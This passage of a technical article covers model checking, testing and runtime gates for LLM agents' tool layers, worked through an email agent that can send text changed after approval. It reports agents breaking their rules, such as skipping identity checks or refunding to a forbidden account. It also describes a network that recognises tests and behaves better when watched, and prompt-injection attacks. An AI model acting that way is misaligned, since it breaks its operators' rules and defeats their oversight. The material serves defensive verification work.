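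Wang and colleagues also calculate how many runs a formal guarantee would need. To estimate the probability of staying safe to within 10 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence, their household tasks would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs each, far more than the 30 they used. They say they wanted to test whether the warnings are useful with little data. Even with the full number of runs, a 10-point margin would be too coarse for an email agent with a 1 percent risk, and the guarantee would not cover errors from a poor choice of states.

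If a TriCEGAR model satisfies a rule, Koohestani and colleagues conclude only that all observed runs satisfy it. An engineer could show this more simply by running the monitor automaton over the log.

### When the agent changes

The counts describe only the network, prompt and tools that produced the log. Suppose an update raises the email agent's chance of sending changed text in S3 from 5 percent to 50 percent. The true risk per run rises from 1 percent to about 9 percent, but the old chain still gives 1 percent.

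Cho and colleagues measured how well such models carry over between four language models that did the same customer-service tasks. When they trained a failure predictor on one language model's runs and tested it on another's, the average AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.79. For the worst pair in one set of tasks, it was 0.56, barely better than guessing. The automata carried over better. One built from a single language model's runs could replay 96 to 99 percent of the average run by another. This suggests that the tools and tasks largely determine which steps occur, while the language model has more influence on how often they occur.

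After an update, the engineer should start new counts rather than add to the old ones, since counts that mix two versions may describe neither. Adding a tool always requires new data. An attacker can also make a rare step common by choosing what the agent reads, and the engineer cannot estimate how often that will happen from a log of ordinary use.

### Choosing between a log and an open choice

If the engineer leaves the network's choices open, the checker can prove that no network can make the repaired email agent send changed text. A learned model can't establish this, because the log contains no information about behaviour outside it. But the learned model can estimate how often an agent breaks the rule. In the example, the faulty agent breaks it in about one run in 100, and in about six in 100 once it has changed an approved text.

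Leaving the choice open is better when a single violation would be unacceptable, when outsiders can influence what the agent reads, or when the company expects to replace the network. A learned model is more useful when some failures are tolerable and the engineer wants to compare two prompts, decide which flaw to repair first, or warn a user during a run. It may also be the only option if the agent depends on an outside service whose code the engineer can't inspect.

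If the tool layer's code is available, the engineer can combine it with the log. The code determines the states and possible steps, and the log supplies only the frequencies. A permitted step that never appears in the log stays in the model, with its probability marked as unknown. The checker can first search all permitted steps for a path to a violation, then use the counts to estimate how often the agent takes that path.

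## Turning counterexample paths into tests of the real agent

A counterexample such as *write, approve, write, send* is a list of tool calls, so an engineer can run it on the real agent. The run shows whether the code allows the path. If the neural network chooses the calls, repeated runs also show how often it takes that path.

The idea of using model checkers to produce tests dates from the late 1990s. Counterexamples normally help an analyst find the cause of a violation, but *Testing with model checkers* (Fraser, Wotawa and Ammann, 2009), a survey of the first decade of this work, notes that they are also very useful as tests.

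### Trap properties

When the model breaks a safety rule, the engineer can use the counterexample as a test. The engineer still needs tests if the model satisfies every rule, because the real code may not behave like the model. A *trap property* can produce them. It is a claim that the engineer expects to be false, written so that the checker's counterexample reaches a chosen situation. The earlier claim that nothing is ever sent was a trap property, and the checker refuted it with the path *write, approve, send*.

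A *coverage criterion* determines which situations the tests have to reach. Okun and Black's *Issues in Software Testing with Model Checkers* explains that for *state coverage*, the engineer claims that the system is never in state 1, never in state 2, and so on. For *transition coverage*, the engineer claims for each permitted step that no path includes it. Rayadurgam and Heimdahl's *Coverage Based Test-Case Generation using Model Checkers* shows how to write such claims in temporal logic.

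The repaired email agent, whose write tool clears the approval, has four reachable states and six steps between them. One trap property per step therefore gives six tests.

| Step to cover | Shortest test |
|---|---|
| First write (S0 to S1) | *write* |
| Another write (S1 to S1) | *write, write* |
| Approval (S1 to S2) | *write, approve* |
| Repeated approval (S2 to S2) | *write, approve, approve* |
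| Write after approval (S2 to S1) | *write, approve, write* |
| Send (S2 to S4) | *write, approve, send* |

The tests *write* and *write, approve* are redundant because longer tests begin with them. A single path of seven calls, *write, write, approve, approve, write, approve, send*, covers all six steps. Running only this path saves time, but if the third call fails, the last four never run.

A tool often checks several conditions at once. Suppose the send tool requires a valid approval, a permitted recipient and a scanned attachment. Testing every combination takes 2³ = 8 tests, and each further condition doubles the number. Makers of aircraft software use a criterion called MC/DC, which needs fewer tests because it only requires them to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Four tests are enough here, one where all three conditions hold and three where a different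 condition fails each time while the other two hold.

The tester also has to replace the model's classes with real data, such as two different texts for "the text has changed". This only works if the path exists in the real system. For testing, Okun and Black require every path of the smaller model to be valid in the full one, whereas a proof needs every real path to have a counterpart in the smaller model. A model limited to two drafts may be too small for a proof, but its paths still make good tests.

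### Full coverage can miss the flaw

The faulty tool layer, which keeps the old approval after a write, would pass all six tests, even though they cover every state and every step of the correct model. During the tests it would accept every call, just as the repaired layer would, and no changed text would go out.

The test *write, approve, write* triggers the fault, because the second write should cancel the approval. But the error is in an internal flag, and the test stops before the send that would reveal it. Okun and Black therefore recommend putting two copies of the model side by side, one of them with a small deliberate change, called a *mutation*. Both copies receive the same calls, and the checker tests the claim that their visible results never differ. If the mutated write tool keeps the old approval, the checker returns *write, approve, write, send*, because only the mutated copy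 sends the email. The drawback is that two copies have more states than one.

In *Specification Test Coverage Adequacy Criteria = Specification Test Generation Inadequacy Criteria?*, Heimdahl, George and Weber measured how well coverage tests find faults. They used a close-to-production model of a commercial aircraft's flight guidance system. State, transition and decision coverage gave 246, 342 and 424 trap properties respectively. Decision coverage requires each yes-or-no expression to be true in one test and false in another. The researchers ran the resulting tests on 100 versions of the model with planted faults. Random tests given the same amount of computing time found more of the faults.

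The coverage tests averaged 1.0 to 1.13 steps. A model checker tends to return the shortest path to the target, and the path ends there, so most of the system's logic never runs. Short counterexamples are easier to read, but they can make weak tests. The experiment covers a single system, so its finding that random tests beat coverage tests may not hold for agents, but the email agent's six tests fail for a similar reason.

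A better approach is to choose tests for their danger. Ammann, Ding and Xu, in *Using a Model Checker to Test Safety Properties*, start from a model that satisfies the safety rule and mutate it. They then look for a path in the correct model that the mutated one could continue into a violation. Each such path gives two tests. In the *failing test*, the system has to reject the dangerous continuation, and in the *passing test*, it has to accept a safe one. For the email agent, the dangerous path is *write, approve*:

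- **Failing test:** *write, approve, write, send*. The tool layer must refuse the send.
- **Passing test:** *write, approve, send*. The tool layer must carry out the send.

The passing test rules out a tool layer that simply refuses every send.

Ammann and colleagues also use the checker to evaluate existing tests. They turn each test into a small model whose only path is that test, then check which trap properties it refutes. A company with thousands of recorded test conversations could use this method to find out whether any of them contains an approval, then a write, then an attempt to send.

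### When the same calls can have different results

When a model has nondeterministic choices, the same inputs can produce several paths, and a counterexample shows only one of them. Fraser and Wotawa (2007) warn in *Test-Case Generation and Coverage Analysis for Nondeterministic Systems Using Model-Checkers* that a test built from such a counterexample can report a correct system as faulty. For example, the path *write, approve, send* assumes the person grants the approval. If the person refuses, the tool layer correctly blocks the send, but a test that expects this exact path records a failure because no email went out.

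In an agent, the open choices come from the network, the tools and people. The tester can control the tools and people by simulating them. If the network's choices are also left open, a fixed script is not enough, because the network may leave the path at any step.

*Optimal Strategies for Testing Nondeterministic Systems* (Nachmanson, Veanes and colleagues, 2004) treats testing as a game. In some states the tester chooses the next step, and in others the system under test moves with known probabilities. A test is then a strategy that specifies the tester's response to each possible move by the system.

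Suppose the tester simulates the user and the approver, and tries to get the email agent's network to send text that was changed after approval. Each time the network asks for a new approval, the approver grants it and the user immediately requests another change. If the network sends the changed text without asking half the time, one change gives a 50 percent chance of a violation, and three changes give 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5 percent, provided the choices are independent.

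### Testers and model checkers on the same programs

Beyer and Lemberger's *Software Verification* (2017) compared six tools that generate tests with four model checkers that read source code directly. Each tool had up to 15 minutes for each of 5,693 C programs, 1,490 of which contained a known bug. The table shows how many of these bugs the tools found.

| Tools | All 1,490 programs | The 1,115 that compile |
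|---|---|---|
| Best tester (KLEE) | 826 | 826 |
| Best model checker (ESBMC-incr) | 949 | 830 |
| All six testers | 887 | 887 |
| All four model checkers | 1,092 | 930 |
| All ten tools | 1,176 | 1,014 |

The best checker found 15 percent more bugs than the best tester, but almost all of its lead came from programs that don't compile. Most of these are device drivers for which the operating system exists only as a model with open choices. A tester can't run such a program, but a checker can still analyse it, just as it can analyse a tool layer without its network.

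Among the programs that compile, the checkers found 127 bugs that no tester found, and the testers found 84 that no checker found. These results support using both methods together. The comparison may favour the checkers, because the programs come from a collection used in a model-checking competition that all four checkers had entered.

The testers also produced an input that triggered each bug they found, whereas a checker's path still needed confirmation. Separate validation tools confirmed only 705 of the best checker's 949 reports. These tools sometimes fail to confirm correct reports, so the other 244 were not necessarily wrong. Beyer and Lemberger recommend that model checkers also output test data.

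### Replaying the path with scripted calls

The engineer can first test a counterexample without the network. A short script replaces the network and requests the calls on the path, in order, from the real tool layer, which is connected to a test mailbox.

1. **Write:** the script saves the text "The price is 100 euros."
2. **Approve:** the script requests approval, and a simulated person grants it.
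3. **Write:** the script changes the text to "The price is 90 euros."
4. **Send:** the script requests the send.

The test then compares the email in the mailbox with the text the simulated person approved. It should not rely on the tool layer's flags, which may be wrong, or on the send tool's return value, since some tools return a success message without acting. According to TLA+'s *Trace validation* guide, engineers found it easy to translate counterexamples by hand into inputs for CCF, software behind some of Microsoft's cloud services.

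If the tool layer rejects a call, the model allows a step that the code doesn't. For example, the real send tool may compare the text with the approved version, a check the engineer left out of the model. The engineer should first rule out a mistake in the test, such as a missing permission for the test mailbox, then correct the model and search again.

If the changed email arrives in the mailbox, the tool layer is faulty. One run is enough to show this because nothing in the run depends on the network. The engineer can then repair the tool layer and keep the script as a test for later versions.

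### Letting the network choose

Replaying the path with the real network shows how urgent the repair is. The tester sets up the situations along the path but leaves every tool call to the network. For the email agent, a simulated user requests an email to a customer, a simulated reviewer approves the draft, and the user then mentions that the price has changed. The network may ask for a new approval, or it may change the text and send it without one.

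The monitor automaton checks the recorded run against the rule. It should read the calls that the tool layer carried out, not the network's account of what it did. An approval counts only if the person granted it.

| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Scripted replay: the tool layer blocks the path | The model is wrong |
| Scripted replay: the path runs to the end | The tool layer is faulty, whatever the network does |
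| Live replay: the network takes the path in some runs | The failure has a measurable rate in these tasks |
| Live replay: the network never takes the path in *n* runs | The rate is probably low in these tasks, but the tool layer is still faulty |

A clean live replay is no reason to leave the flaw in place, because a new network or prompt could still trigger it.

### How many runs are enough

Suppose the person approves the first draft in 90 percent of tasks. The network rewrites 2 percent of the approved texts, and sends half of the rewritten ones without a fresh approval. The flaw then appears in

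0.9 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.009,

or 0.9 percent of tasks. The chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent runs is 1 − 0.991ⁿ. This reaches 95 percent at n = 332.

If the tester stops after 300 runs without a violation, the highest violation rate that is still plausible is the one at which 300 clean runs would have a 5 percent chance. Solving (1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives p = 0.0099, or about 1 percent. For n clean runs, this 95 percent upper bound is approximately 3/n. The true rate of 0.9 percent is below the bound, so 300 clean runs are compatible with a flaw that affects nine customers in a thousand. At that rate, all 300 runs would be clean about 7 percent of the time.

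The bound applies only to the kind of prompts the tester used. Suppose the 300 runs consist of ten tasks repeated 30 times each, and the network fails only when an email thread contains two languages, as in 5 percent of real tasks. If the tester picked the ten tasks at random, the chance that none of them has such a thread is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. If none does, repeating them more times would never reveal the failure. With 300 different tasks, the tester would almost certainly include some of these threads.

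### Starting partway along the path

Most of the 332 runs never reach the dangerous situation, because the network rarely rewrites an approved text. The tester can avoid these runs by starting the test later on the path.

| Starting point | Chance of a violation per run | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| No text yet (S0) | 0.9% | 332 |
| Text just approved (S2) | 1% | 299 |
| Text changed since approval (S3) | 50% | 5 |

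Starting after the approval saves little, since approvals are common. The large saving comes from starting after the rare step, the rewrite.

The tester can still calculate the overall rate by multiplying the rate from S3 by the share of real tasks that reach S3. That share is 0.9 × 0.02 = 1.8 percent here. For a network with a lower rate, 100 clean runs from S3 would put the upper bound there at about 3 percent, and the overall bound at about 0.05 percent. Getting the same overall bound from full runs would take about 5,600 clean runs. However, the calculation depends on the 1.8 percent figure, which has to come from logs of real use.

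To start at S3, the tester usually gives the network an invented history in which it has already written the text, obtained approval and rewritten the text. The network may respond differently to this history than to one it produced itself. Suppose it fails to ask for new approval in half of real cases, mainly in long conversations where dozens of messages separate the approval from the rewrite. If the invented history has only four messages, the network asks every time, and the test shows a failure rate of zero. An invented history can also exaggerate the problem if it contains a careless rewrite that this network would never make, because the network may continue in the same careless style.

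A safer method is to take real runs that reached S3, cut them off after the rewrite, and let the network continue from there several times. The tool layer has to be in the matching state, with the same draft and stored approval. If there are no such runs, the tester can have the simulated user request the change, so the network makes the rewrite itself.

Test results can also be misleading if the network recognises that it is being tested. An address such as "test@example.com" or an implausibly tidy mailbox may be enough of a clue. Suppose the network skips approval 50 percent of the time in real use, but recognises four out of five tests and always requests approval in those. The measured rate of skipped approvals is then 10 percent. If the network recognises every test, the measured rate is zero however many runs the tester makes. Realistic data makes recognition less likely, and the tester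 can check for the problem by running the monitor over logs of real use and comparing the rates from S3. The scripted replay avoids the problem because it doesn't involve the network.

### Checking that the model matches the code

A scripted replay shows that the code can follow one particular path of the model. For a proof about the model to apply to the code, the model must include every path the code can take. *Trace validation* tests this by recording runs of the real code and checking whether the model allows them. As Merz describes in *Trace Validation for TLA+*, the engineer adds logging that records each step in the model's terms. The checker then searches for a path in the model that fits the record.

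Trace validation could reveal the subject-line tool from the earlier example, which the engineer had left out of the model. A recorded run might be *write, approve, edit subject, send*, and the model has no step that matches *edit subject*. But trace validation can find this gap only if a recorded run uses the tool.

A small number of runs can be enough to find errors. Kuppe, in *Validating System Executions with the TLA+ Tools*, reports that traces from about 15 existing tests revealed several mistakes in the model of CCF; engineers had written the model after the software. Engineers at the software company Datadog run such checks continuously on production systems. Couvrat (2026), in *How we continuously validate formal specifications in production*, reports that these checks uncovered a subtle bug that conventional testing had missed.

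Some gaps are harder to notice because the model treats several operations as one. *Multi-Grained Specifications for Distributed System Model Checking and Verification* (2024) gives an example from ZooKeeper, a widely used coordination service, in which several concurrent operations carry out a single action in the protocol. A model of the protocol alone can't show bugs that arise when these operations overlap.

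The repaired email agent could have the same problem. Suppose its write tool saves the new text and then clears the approval in a separate database operation. If the network requests a write and a send at the same time, the send may run between the two operations and transmit the new text under the old approval. In the model, a write is a single step, so the search finds no violation. To reproduce such a path, the test has to force the operations into this order, because an ordinary run may almost never produce it.

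The most thorough recent example concerns Raft, a protocol that keeps copies of data consistent across several servers. Researchers have proved the protocol correct, but Lim reports in *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* that the testing company Antithesis found bugs in every implementation it tested. Many implementations change the protocol to make it faster, or add features that the proof doesn't cover.

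In Antithesis' *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (2026), Rohan Padhye and Hillel Wayne had Claude Fable 5.2 derive TLA+ models from the code of two widely used Raft libraries, etcd-raft and HashiCorp Raft. Padhye and Wayne reviewed the safety rules and decided which features to include. They then alternated between model checking, running the software under test and attempting proofs, each of which exposed bugs in the code or gaps in the model. They continued until they could prove the model safe and every test run conformed to it.

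The proofs show, for instance, that the servers never apply conflicting entries. They cover the libraries' designs with the fixes applied, and only the features in the model. Only test runs check the code against the model, so the code could still behave differently on a path that no run took. This is weaker evidence about the code than a proof about the code itself, but much stronger than a model that nobody has compared with the code.

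A tool layer is usually simpler than a Raft library, so its engineer can often compare it with the model directly. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, suggest running an executable model and the real program on the same generated inputs and comparing the results. The email agent has three calls, so there are only 1,092 sequences of one to six calls. A script could run them all on both the repaired model and the real tool layer. If the real tool layer still had the old flaw, the shortest sequence with a different result would be *write, approve, write, send*.

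### The bugs in Anthropic's Agent SDK

In September 2026, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, reported using this kind of modelling on the Claude Agent SDK, a library that provides much of the tool layer for agents built with it. With a couple of short prompts, Cherny had Claude Opus 5.5 formalize the code in the proof language Lean, and sometimes in TLA+. This led to 16 pull requests that fixed bugs and race conditions (errors that depend on the order in which concurrent operations finish).

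Some readers concluded that anyone could now verify software with a prompt. Others replied that nobody knew what the proofs verified. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells formal verification, think the critics are half right. They accept that the bugs are real but point out that finding bugs doesn't show that the rest of the code is correct. When a language model translates code into a formal model, the result is an interpretation of the code, and it can omit an error path without causing any proof to fail.

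In one benchmark, formal models written by leading language models were almost always valid in form but scored only about 46 percent on agreement with the real code. When the researchers asked Claude for a model of etcd's Raft library, it essentially reproduced the one in the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with etcd. Later work by Antithesis suggests that a newer language model can do much better when people repeatedly test its output against the running software.

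An inaccurate model is less of a problem for bug finding than for a proof, because a single scripted replay exposes a false path.

Wayne (2026) also points out in *What TLA+ can and can't check* that a TLA+ rule has to hold for each path by itself, so TLA+ can't check statistical claims about many paths. It can show that the faulty email agent may send changed text, but it can't express the claim that this happens in fewer than 1 percent of tasks.

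### Scenario tests and graded traces

Many developers test agents without a formal model. ASSERT, an open-source tool described in Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths*, turns a written requirement into realistic conversations, runs them on the live agent and records every tool call. In Microsoft's example, a bank's support agent had to verify authorization before it read or changed the data of certain sensitive customers. The agent did this correctly for deposit accounts, but the services for loans, brokerage and client records, which developers had added later, never called the check. In a fixed set of 72 prompts, 8 percent of the results violated the requirement.

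A model checker would find this gap in one or two steps if the model included all four services. But an engineer who forgot the check for loans might also leave loans out of the model. ASSERT ran the real agent, so it didn't depend on anyone's list of what the code contains. However, it tests only the conversations it generates. After Microsoft moved the check into a common rule, none of the 72 prompts produced a violation, which by itself only puts an upper bound of about 4 percent on the violation rate. The rule's code is stronger evidence, because it applies the same check to every service.

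ASSERT also measures whether the agent still handles legitimate requests, much like the passing tests of Ammann and colleagues. In a second example, about customers who falsely claim authority, a stricter prompt removed all observed violations, but the share of legitimate requests that the agent handled wrongly rose from 27 to 47 percent.

Other tools grade completed runs. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) introduced AgentPex, which uses a language model to extract rules from an agent's instructions and judge whether a recorded run followed them. The researchers applied it to 424 customer-service runs by three older language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke at least one procedural rule in 48 (83 percent) of 58 runs in which it achieved a perfect result.

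That figure overstates the problem, because in 449 of the 723 violations AgentPex found in this model's runs, the agent had merely written to the customer in the same message as a tool call. More seriously, o4-mini skipped a required identity check seven times. A test that checks only the final result can miss this, just as it would miss a changed email that happened to contain the right price.

AgentPex needs no model of the tool layer, and it can check rules that have no formal definition, such as a ban on subjective comments. It is less suitable for rules about order. A monitor automaton can check "verify identity before changing the account" exactly, with almost no computation, while AgentPex takes about nine language-model calls and 139 seconds per run. Human reviewers found no false alarms among 13 of the reported violations, but the sample is small, and Sharma and colleagues did not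 measure whether repeated grading gives the same scores. AgentPex also can't find violations that the agent could commit but hasn't.

### Formal checks beside model judges and physicians

*Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* (2026) directly compares these kinds of evidence in medicine: a formal check based on the solver Z3, random tests, and two language models acting as judges. It tests them on 832 artificial sets of clinical rules and state machines, such as rules for prescribing drugs or for following up a patient's needs over several visits. Of these, 612 violated a safety rule.

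| Method | Violations found (of 612) | False alarms (of 220) | Time per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal check | 612 | 0 | 0.003 seconds |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 612 | 0 | 5.9 seconds |
| Qwen3-8B as judge | 602 | 11 | 30.2 seconds |
| 1,000 random tests per item | 569 | 0 | 0.004 seconds |

Three physicians also reviewed 30 of the items. By majority vote, they found 16 of the 20 violations and raised one false alarm. On the same items, random testing found 18 violations, and the formal check and the language-model judge found all 20.

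The formal check therefore did not find more than the best language model. It was faster, and it can prove that a finite set of rules is safe for every input, while the language model's perfect score on 832 items doesn't guarantee that it would judge the next one correctly. The conditions were also unusually favorable to both methods, because each received a complete, exact set of rules and didn't have to work out what a real agent's software does.

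Random testing failed mainly when many conditions had to coincide. It found every violation that depended on up to four conditions or visits, but only 57 percent of those that depended on six and 36 percent of those that depended on twelve. A checker is therefore much more useful for a flaw that needs a dozen particular calls in the right order than for the email agent's flaw, which needs only four.

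The researchers replayed every counterexample on the original rules, and all were real. They also found a bug in their checker, which for a time reported some unfinished searches as proofs of safety. Replaying counterexamples can't reveal this kind of error, because a false proof has no path to replay. They caught the bug because they had worked out the correct answers separately, by going through the possible inputs and states without a solver.

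## Repairing the tool layer and blocking what remains at run time

Once a scripted replay has confirmed a path, the engineer should change the tool layer so that some step on the path becomes impossible. The faulty email agent can be repaired in two ways. The write tool can clear the approval, as in the repair used so far, or the approval tool can store a copy of the approved text and the send tool can reject any other text.

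Comparing the texts is safer because it puts the check in one place. If a programmer adds a tool that edits the subject line without clearing the approval, the first repair fails. The comparison still blocks the email, as long as it includes the subject line.

The engineer then updates the model and searches again. With the comparison in place, sending requires *approved* to be true and *changed* to be false. The search reaches S0 to S4 but not the bad state S5. In S3, where the text has changed since approval, the agent can still write or ask for a new approval, and an approval leads back to S2. The engineer should recheck all the rules and the witness *write, approve, send*, because a repair can break something else.

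The path *write, approve, write, send* then becomes a regression test, which the engineer runs after every change to the software. The engineer has to save the path, because the checker can't produce it from the repaired model. The test now passes if the tool layer rejects the last call and the mailbox stays empty.

### Checking the right condition

A check in the send tool can also be too strict. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that read a record and plan an action while another process changes the record. Some changes, such as a withdrawn approval, make the action unsafe, while others, such as a new audit entry, are harmless. The paper compares three checks on 16 kinds of operation in a PostgreSQL database.

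| Question the check answers | Harmless changes that blocked the action | Attempts completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| Has anything in the system changed? | 100% | 29.0% |
| Has this record's version number changed? | 80% | 38.1% |
| Do the conditions for a safe action still hold? | 0% | 74.4% |

None of the three checks let an unsafe write through in the situations the declared conditions covered. For the email agent, checking the version number could block an email because someone had added a label to the draft, while comparing the texts would block it only if the text had changed.

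The check and the write also have to be a single database operation. When the program checked first and wrote afterwards, and the researchers timed the change to fall between the two steps, 45.5 percent of attempts ended in an unsafe write, the same share as with no check. If the check uses version numbers, the tool layer should record which version the network read. When the network supplied the number, 4.9 percent of decisions led to an unsafe write, because some models gave a wrong number that happened to match the new version.

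### Why a new prompt or more training is not enough

Instead of repairing the tool layer, the engineer could train or prompt the network to seek approval after every change. This may make the failure rarer, but a network that has learned to avoid the path the checker returned may still take another. The faulty tool layer allows 247 violating paths of up to ten calls, including *write, write, approve, approve, write, send*, and each can occur with any text. Either repair of the tool layer removes all 247.

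*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a network breaking a rule in its own prompt. A customer-service agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had instructions to send refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card, but it tried to send one to PayPal when a simulated customer who had paid by credit card insisted. The model followed all the rules in only 24 percent of 17 retail tasks designed to provoke violations. Newer models may do better, but a higher success rate would not prove that a model always follows the rules.

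Training has a similar limit. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) trained a small language model with a reward for following rules about the order and arguments of its tool calls. Its average compliance rose from 0.562 to 0.775, where 1 means it followed every rule. The improvement carried over to kinds of task not in the training data, but the model still broke many rules.

### An automatic repair loop

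For the email agent, a person reads the counterexample and decides what to change. *TraceFix* gives this job to a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, which designs the protocol that several agents use to coordinate. The loop has four steps:

1. Claude reads a description of the task and lists the agents, the locks they share and the channels on which they can send each other messages.
2. It writes each agent's steps in PlusCal, a notation similar to a programming language, which a tool translates into TLA+.
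3. TLC searches for deadlocks, for two agents holding the same lock, and for locks still held or messages still unread when the agents have finished.
4. If TLC finds a violation, Claude receives the path and edits the agents' steps. The loop then returns to step 3.

The researchers ran the loop on 48 tasks, and all the protocols eventually passed. Thirty (62.5 percent) passed at the first attempt, and none needed more than four repairs. Of the 16 easy tasks, 14 passed at the first attempt, compared with only 4 of the 16 hard ones. All nine tasks that used only locks passed at the first attempt, probably because taking locks in a fixed order is a well-known pattern. The failures came from tasks that combined messages with retries, branches or long exchanges.

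One of the hard tasks was to write a survey paper with seven agents. In the first version of the protocol, a data analyst answered one request from each researcher and then stopped. TLC found a path on which the reviewer asked a researcher for a revision, and the researcher sent the analyst a second request. The analyst had already stopped, so the researcher waited for the analyst, the reviewer for the researcher and the editor for the reviewer. Claude changed the analyst's steps to keep answering requests until each researcher reported being done. A second repair fixed the same mistake in the reviewer's steps, and the protocol then passed.

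A person would find this 97-step path hard to predict. But the loop proves only the four properties that TLC tests, within the model's limits. A language model that edits a protocol until it passes may also remove behaviour that the task needs, as some repairs did when they simplified the retries. Witnesses for the important outcomes would reveal some of these losses.

### Running agents on a verified protocol

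The researchers then had language models carry out the tasks with simulated tools. Each agent's prompt contained its part of the verified protocol, and a monitor rejected any message or lock request that the protocol did not declare. They compared this set-up with three others:

- **Prompts only:** The agents had the same tools and prompts derived from the protocol, but the monitor checked only that each tool existed.
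- **Mediator:** A program managed all locks and messages for the agents.
- **Chat room:** The agents had no locks or channels and coordinated by talking.

The comparison covered 3,456 runs with two models and up to two injected tool failures per run. The table shows the results for the stronger model, GPT-5 mini. In a *livelock*, agents keep acting without making progress.

| Set-up | Average share of objectives met | Runs that met all objectives | Runs with deadlock or livelock |
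|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 89.4% | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| Prompts only | 86.2% | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| Mediator | 78.4% | 44.7% | 4.5% |
| Chat room | 75.0% | 29.3% | 32.6% |

The mediator had the fewest deadlocks but often left tasks unfinished, because it could not adapt when a tool failed unexpectedly. The monitor let the agents work around such failures.

With the weaker GPT-5 nano, the average share of objectives met fell by about 15 points with the monitor or the mediator, and by 30 to 36 points with prompts only or in the chat room. The researchers credit the verified protocol for the smaller drop. But the prompts-only agents also had instructions from the protocol, and their results fell about as much as those in the chat room, so enforcement seems to have made most of the difference.

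A separate experiment tested the value of the repairs on 15 tasks. Agents worked under the same monitor with either a verified protocol or a version that had failed TLC's check. Over 270 runs, 31.1 percent of those with unverified protocols ended in deadlock or livelock, compared with 14.1 percent of those with verified ones. The average share of objectives met rose from 72.6 to 82.1 percent. The difference was smallest when no tool failed and largest with injected failures, which force agents onto the retry paths where many of the faults were.

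Some agents with verified protocols still deadlocked because they didn't follow the protocol's order of steps. The monitor checks whether a lock or channel exists and whether the agent may use it, but not whether the protocol allows that operation at that moment. Suppose the protocol requires every agent to take lock A before lock B. If one agent takes B first while another holds A, each can end up waiting for the other's lock, even though the monitor approved every request. To prevent this, the monitor would have to track each agent's position in the protocol, which *TraceFix* proposes as an extension.

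### Using the rule as a gate

The monitor automaton that marks bad paths during the search can also run alongside the real agent, as a *gate* that checks each call before the tool layer executes it. If a call would move the automaton to the bad state, the gate refuses it and leaves the automaton's state unchanged. This works for any safety rule the gate can evaluate, because every violation has a step that completes it, and the gate can refuse that step. The chains that ProbGuard learns from logs can trigger a warning earlier, but they rely on estimated probabilities.

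No single call breaks a liveness rule, so a gate can only test such a rule when the agent tries to finish.

Four recent systems show how much gates can differ. Agent-C (Kamath et al.) uses the solver Z3 to check, before each call runs, whether the calls so far plus the new one could still be part of a run that satisfies the rules. If not, Agent-C discards the call and has the network write another. With open models, it can go back to the start of the tool call instead of prompting the model again, which used up to 40 percent fewer input tokens. Kamath and colleagues prove that the rules can still be satisfied after any call Agent-C allows. The proof assumes that no other process changes the tools' data, but another process did change it in the database experiments above.

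In its milder setting, AgentLTL, the system by Elkoussy and Perez, blocks a violating call and gives a warning, but lets the call through if the agent repeats it unchanged. This helped five of seven models and slightly reduced the compliance of two strong ones. The stricter setting ends the run after three violations of the same rule. Under this setting, three models complied less than they did with no gate, because they had no chance to recover.

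*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) starts from a written manual, such as a company's rules for booking travel. A language model translates the manual into temporal rules and conditions on the arguments of tool calls. MENTOR uses the temporal rules to build a game in which the agent chooses calls and the environment chooses the results. It marks a call as unsafe if the call breaks a rule immediately or makes a later violation unavoidable. It also marks the calls that bring the task closer to completion. If an agent tries to book a train before checking the distance, MENTOR blocks the booking and suggests the distance check. Without such suggestions, agents often repeated the blocked call.

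MENTOR uses one language model to translate the manual and a second to turn the task and any free-text tool results into values that the rules can use. An error in either step can make the gate enforce the wrong thing.

Tether, the system by Sistla and colleagues, handles shell commands, which can do almost anything. It runs each command on a temporary copy of the file system, records the command's requests to the operating system, and holds outgoing network traffic. It uses these records to infer actions such as copying or uploading a file. The changes take effect only if the rules permit every action.

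Each file has a label, such as public or sensitive, and a copy gets the original's label. In the earlier example of the overwritten report, Tether therefore allows the first upload and blocks the second. If a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether assumes that data may have passed from the first to the second, which can cause false alarms.

The researchers proved several properties of the rule engine in Lean, for example that no other rule can override a refusal by a required one. These proofs take the inferred actions as given, so the researchers tested the inference for errors with generated scripts that move data between files in many different ways.

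| System | What it checks | Main cost | Effect on results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | Order of calls, arguments, earlier results, tool data | 44% more time per ordinary task with Qwen3-32B | Retail tasks completed within the rules: 76.5% to 80.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| AgentLTL | Order, number and arguments of calls | Experts have to write the rules | Average compliance with warnings: higher for five models, lower for two |
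| MENTOR | Order of calls, arguments, unfinished duties | One translation per manual, then up to 1.2 cents per task | Airline tasks passed in all of five runs: 34% to 61% with GPT-5.4 mini |
| Tether | Effects of shell commands on files, network and privileges | An isolated, traced run of every command | Harmless runs blocked: 2.3% and 5.0% on two benchmarks |

Only Tether's figures directly measure how often a gate stops harmless work. Task success is a less direct measure because it combines the damage from false alarms with the benefit of corrected mistakes. Tether blocked every attack within its scope on both benchmarks, but that scope excludes attacks that act through untraced services, such as a database, and attacks that break no data-flow rule.

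### False alarms on recorded attacks

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, measured how well five generic rules work across many applications. The rules require approval before an agent deletes something, disables a protection, makes a payment, sends data out, or changes a device or setting. They applied the rules to recorded runs from two collections of attacks on agents. In AgentDojo, attackers hide instructions in the data that an agent reads. In STAC, attackers combine tool calls that each look harmless.

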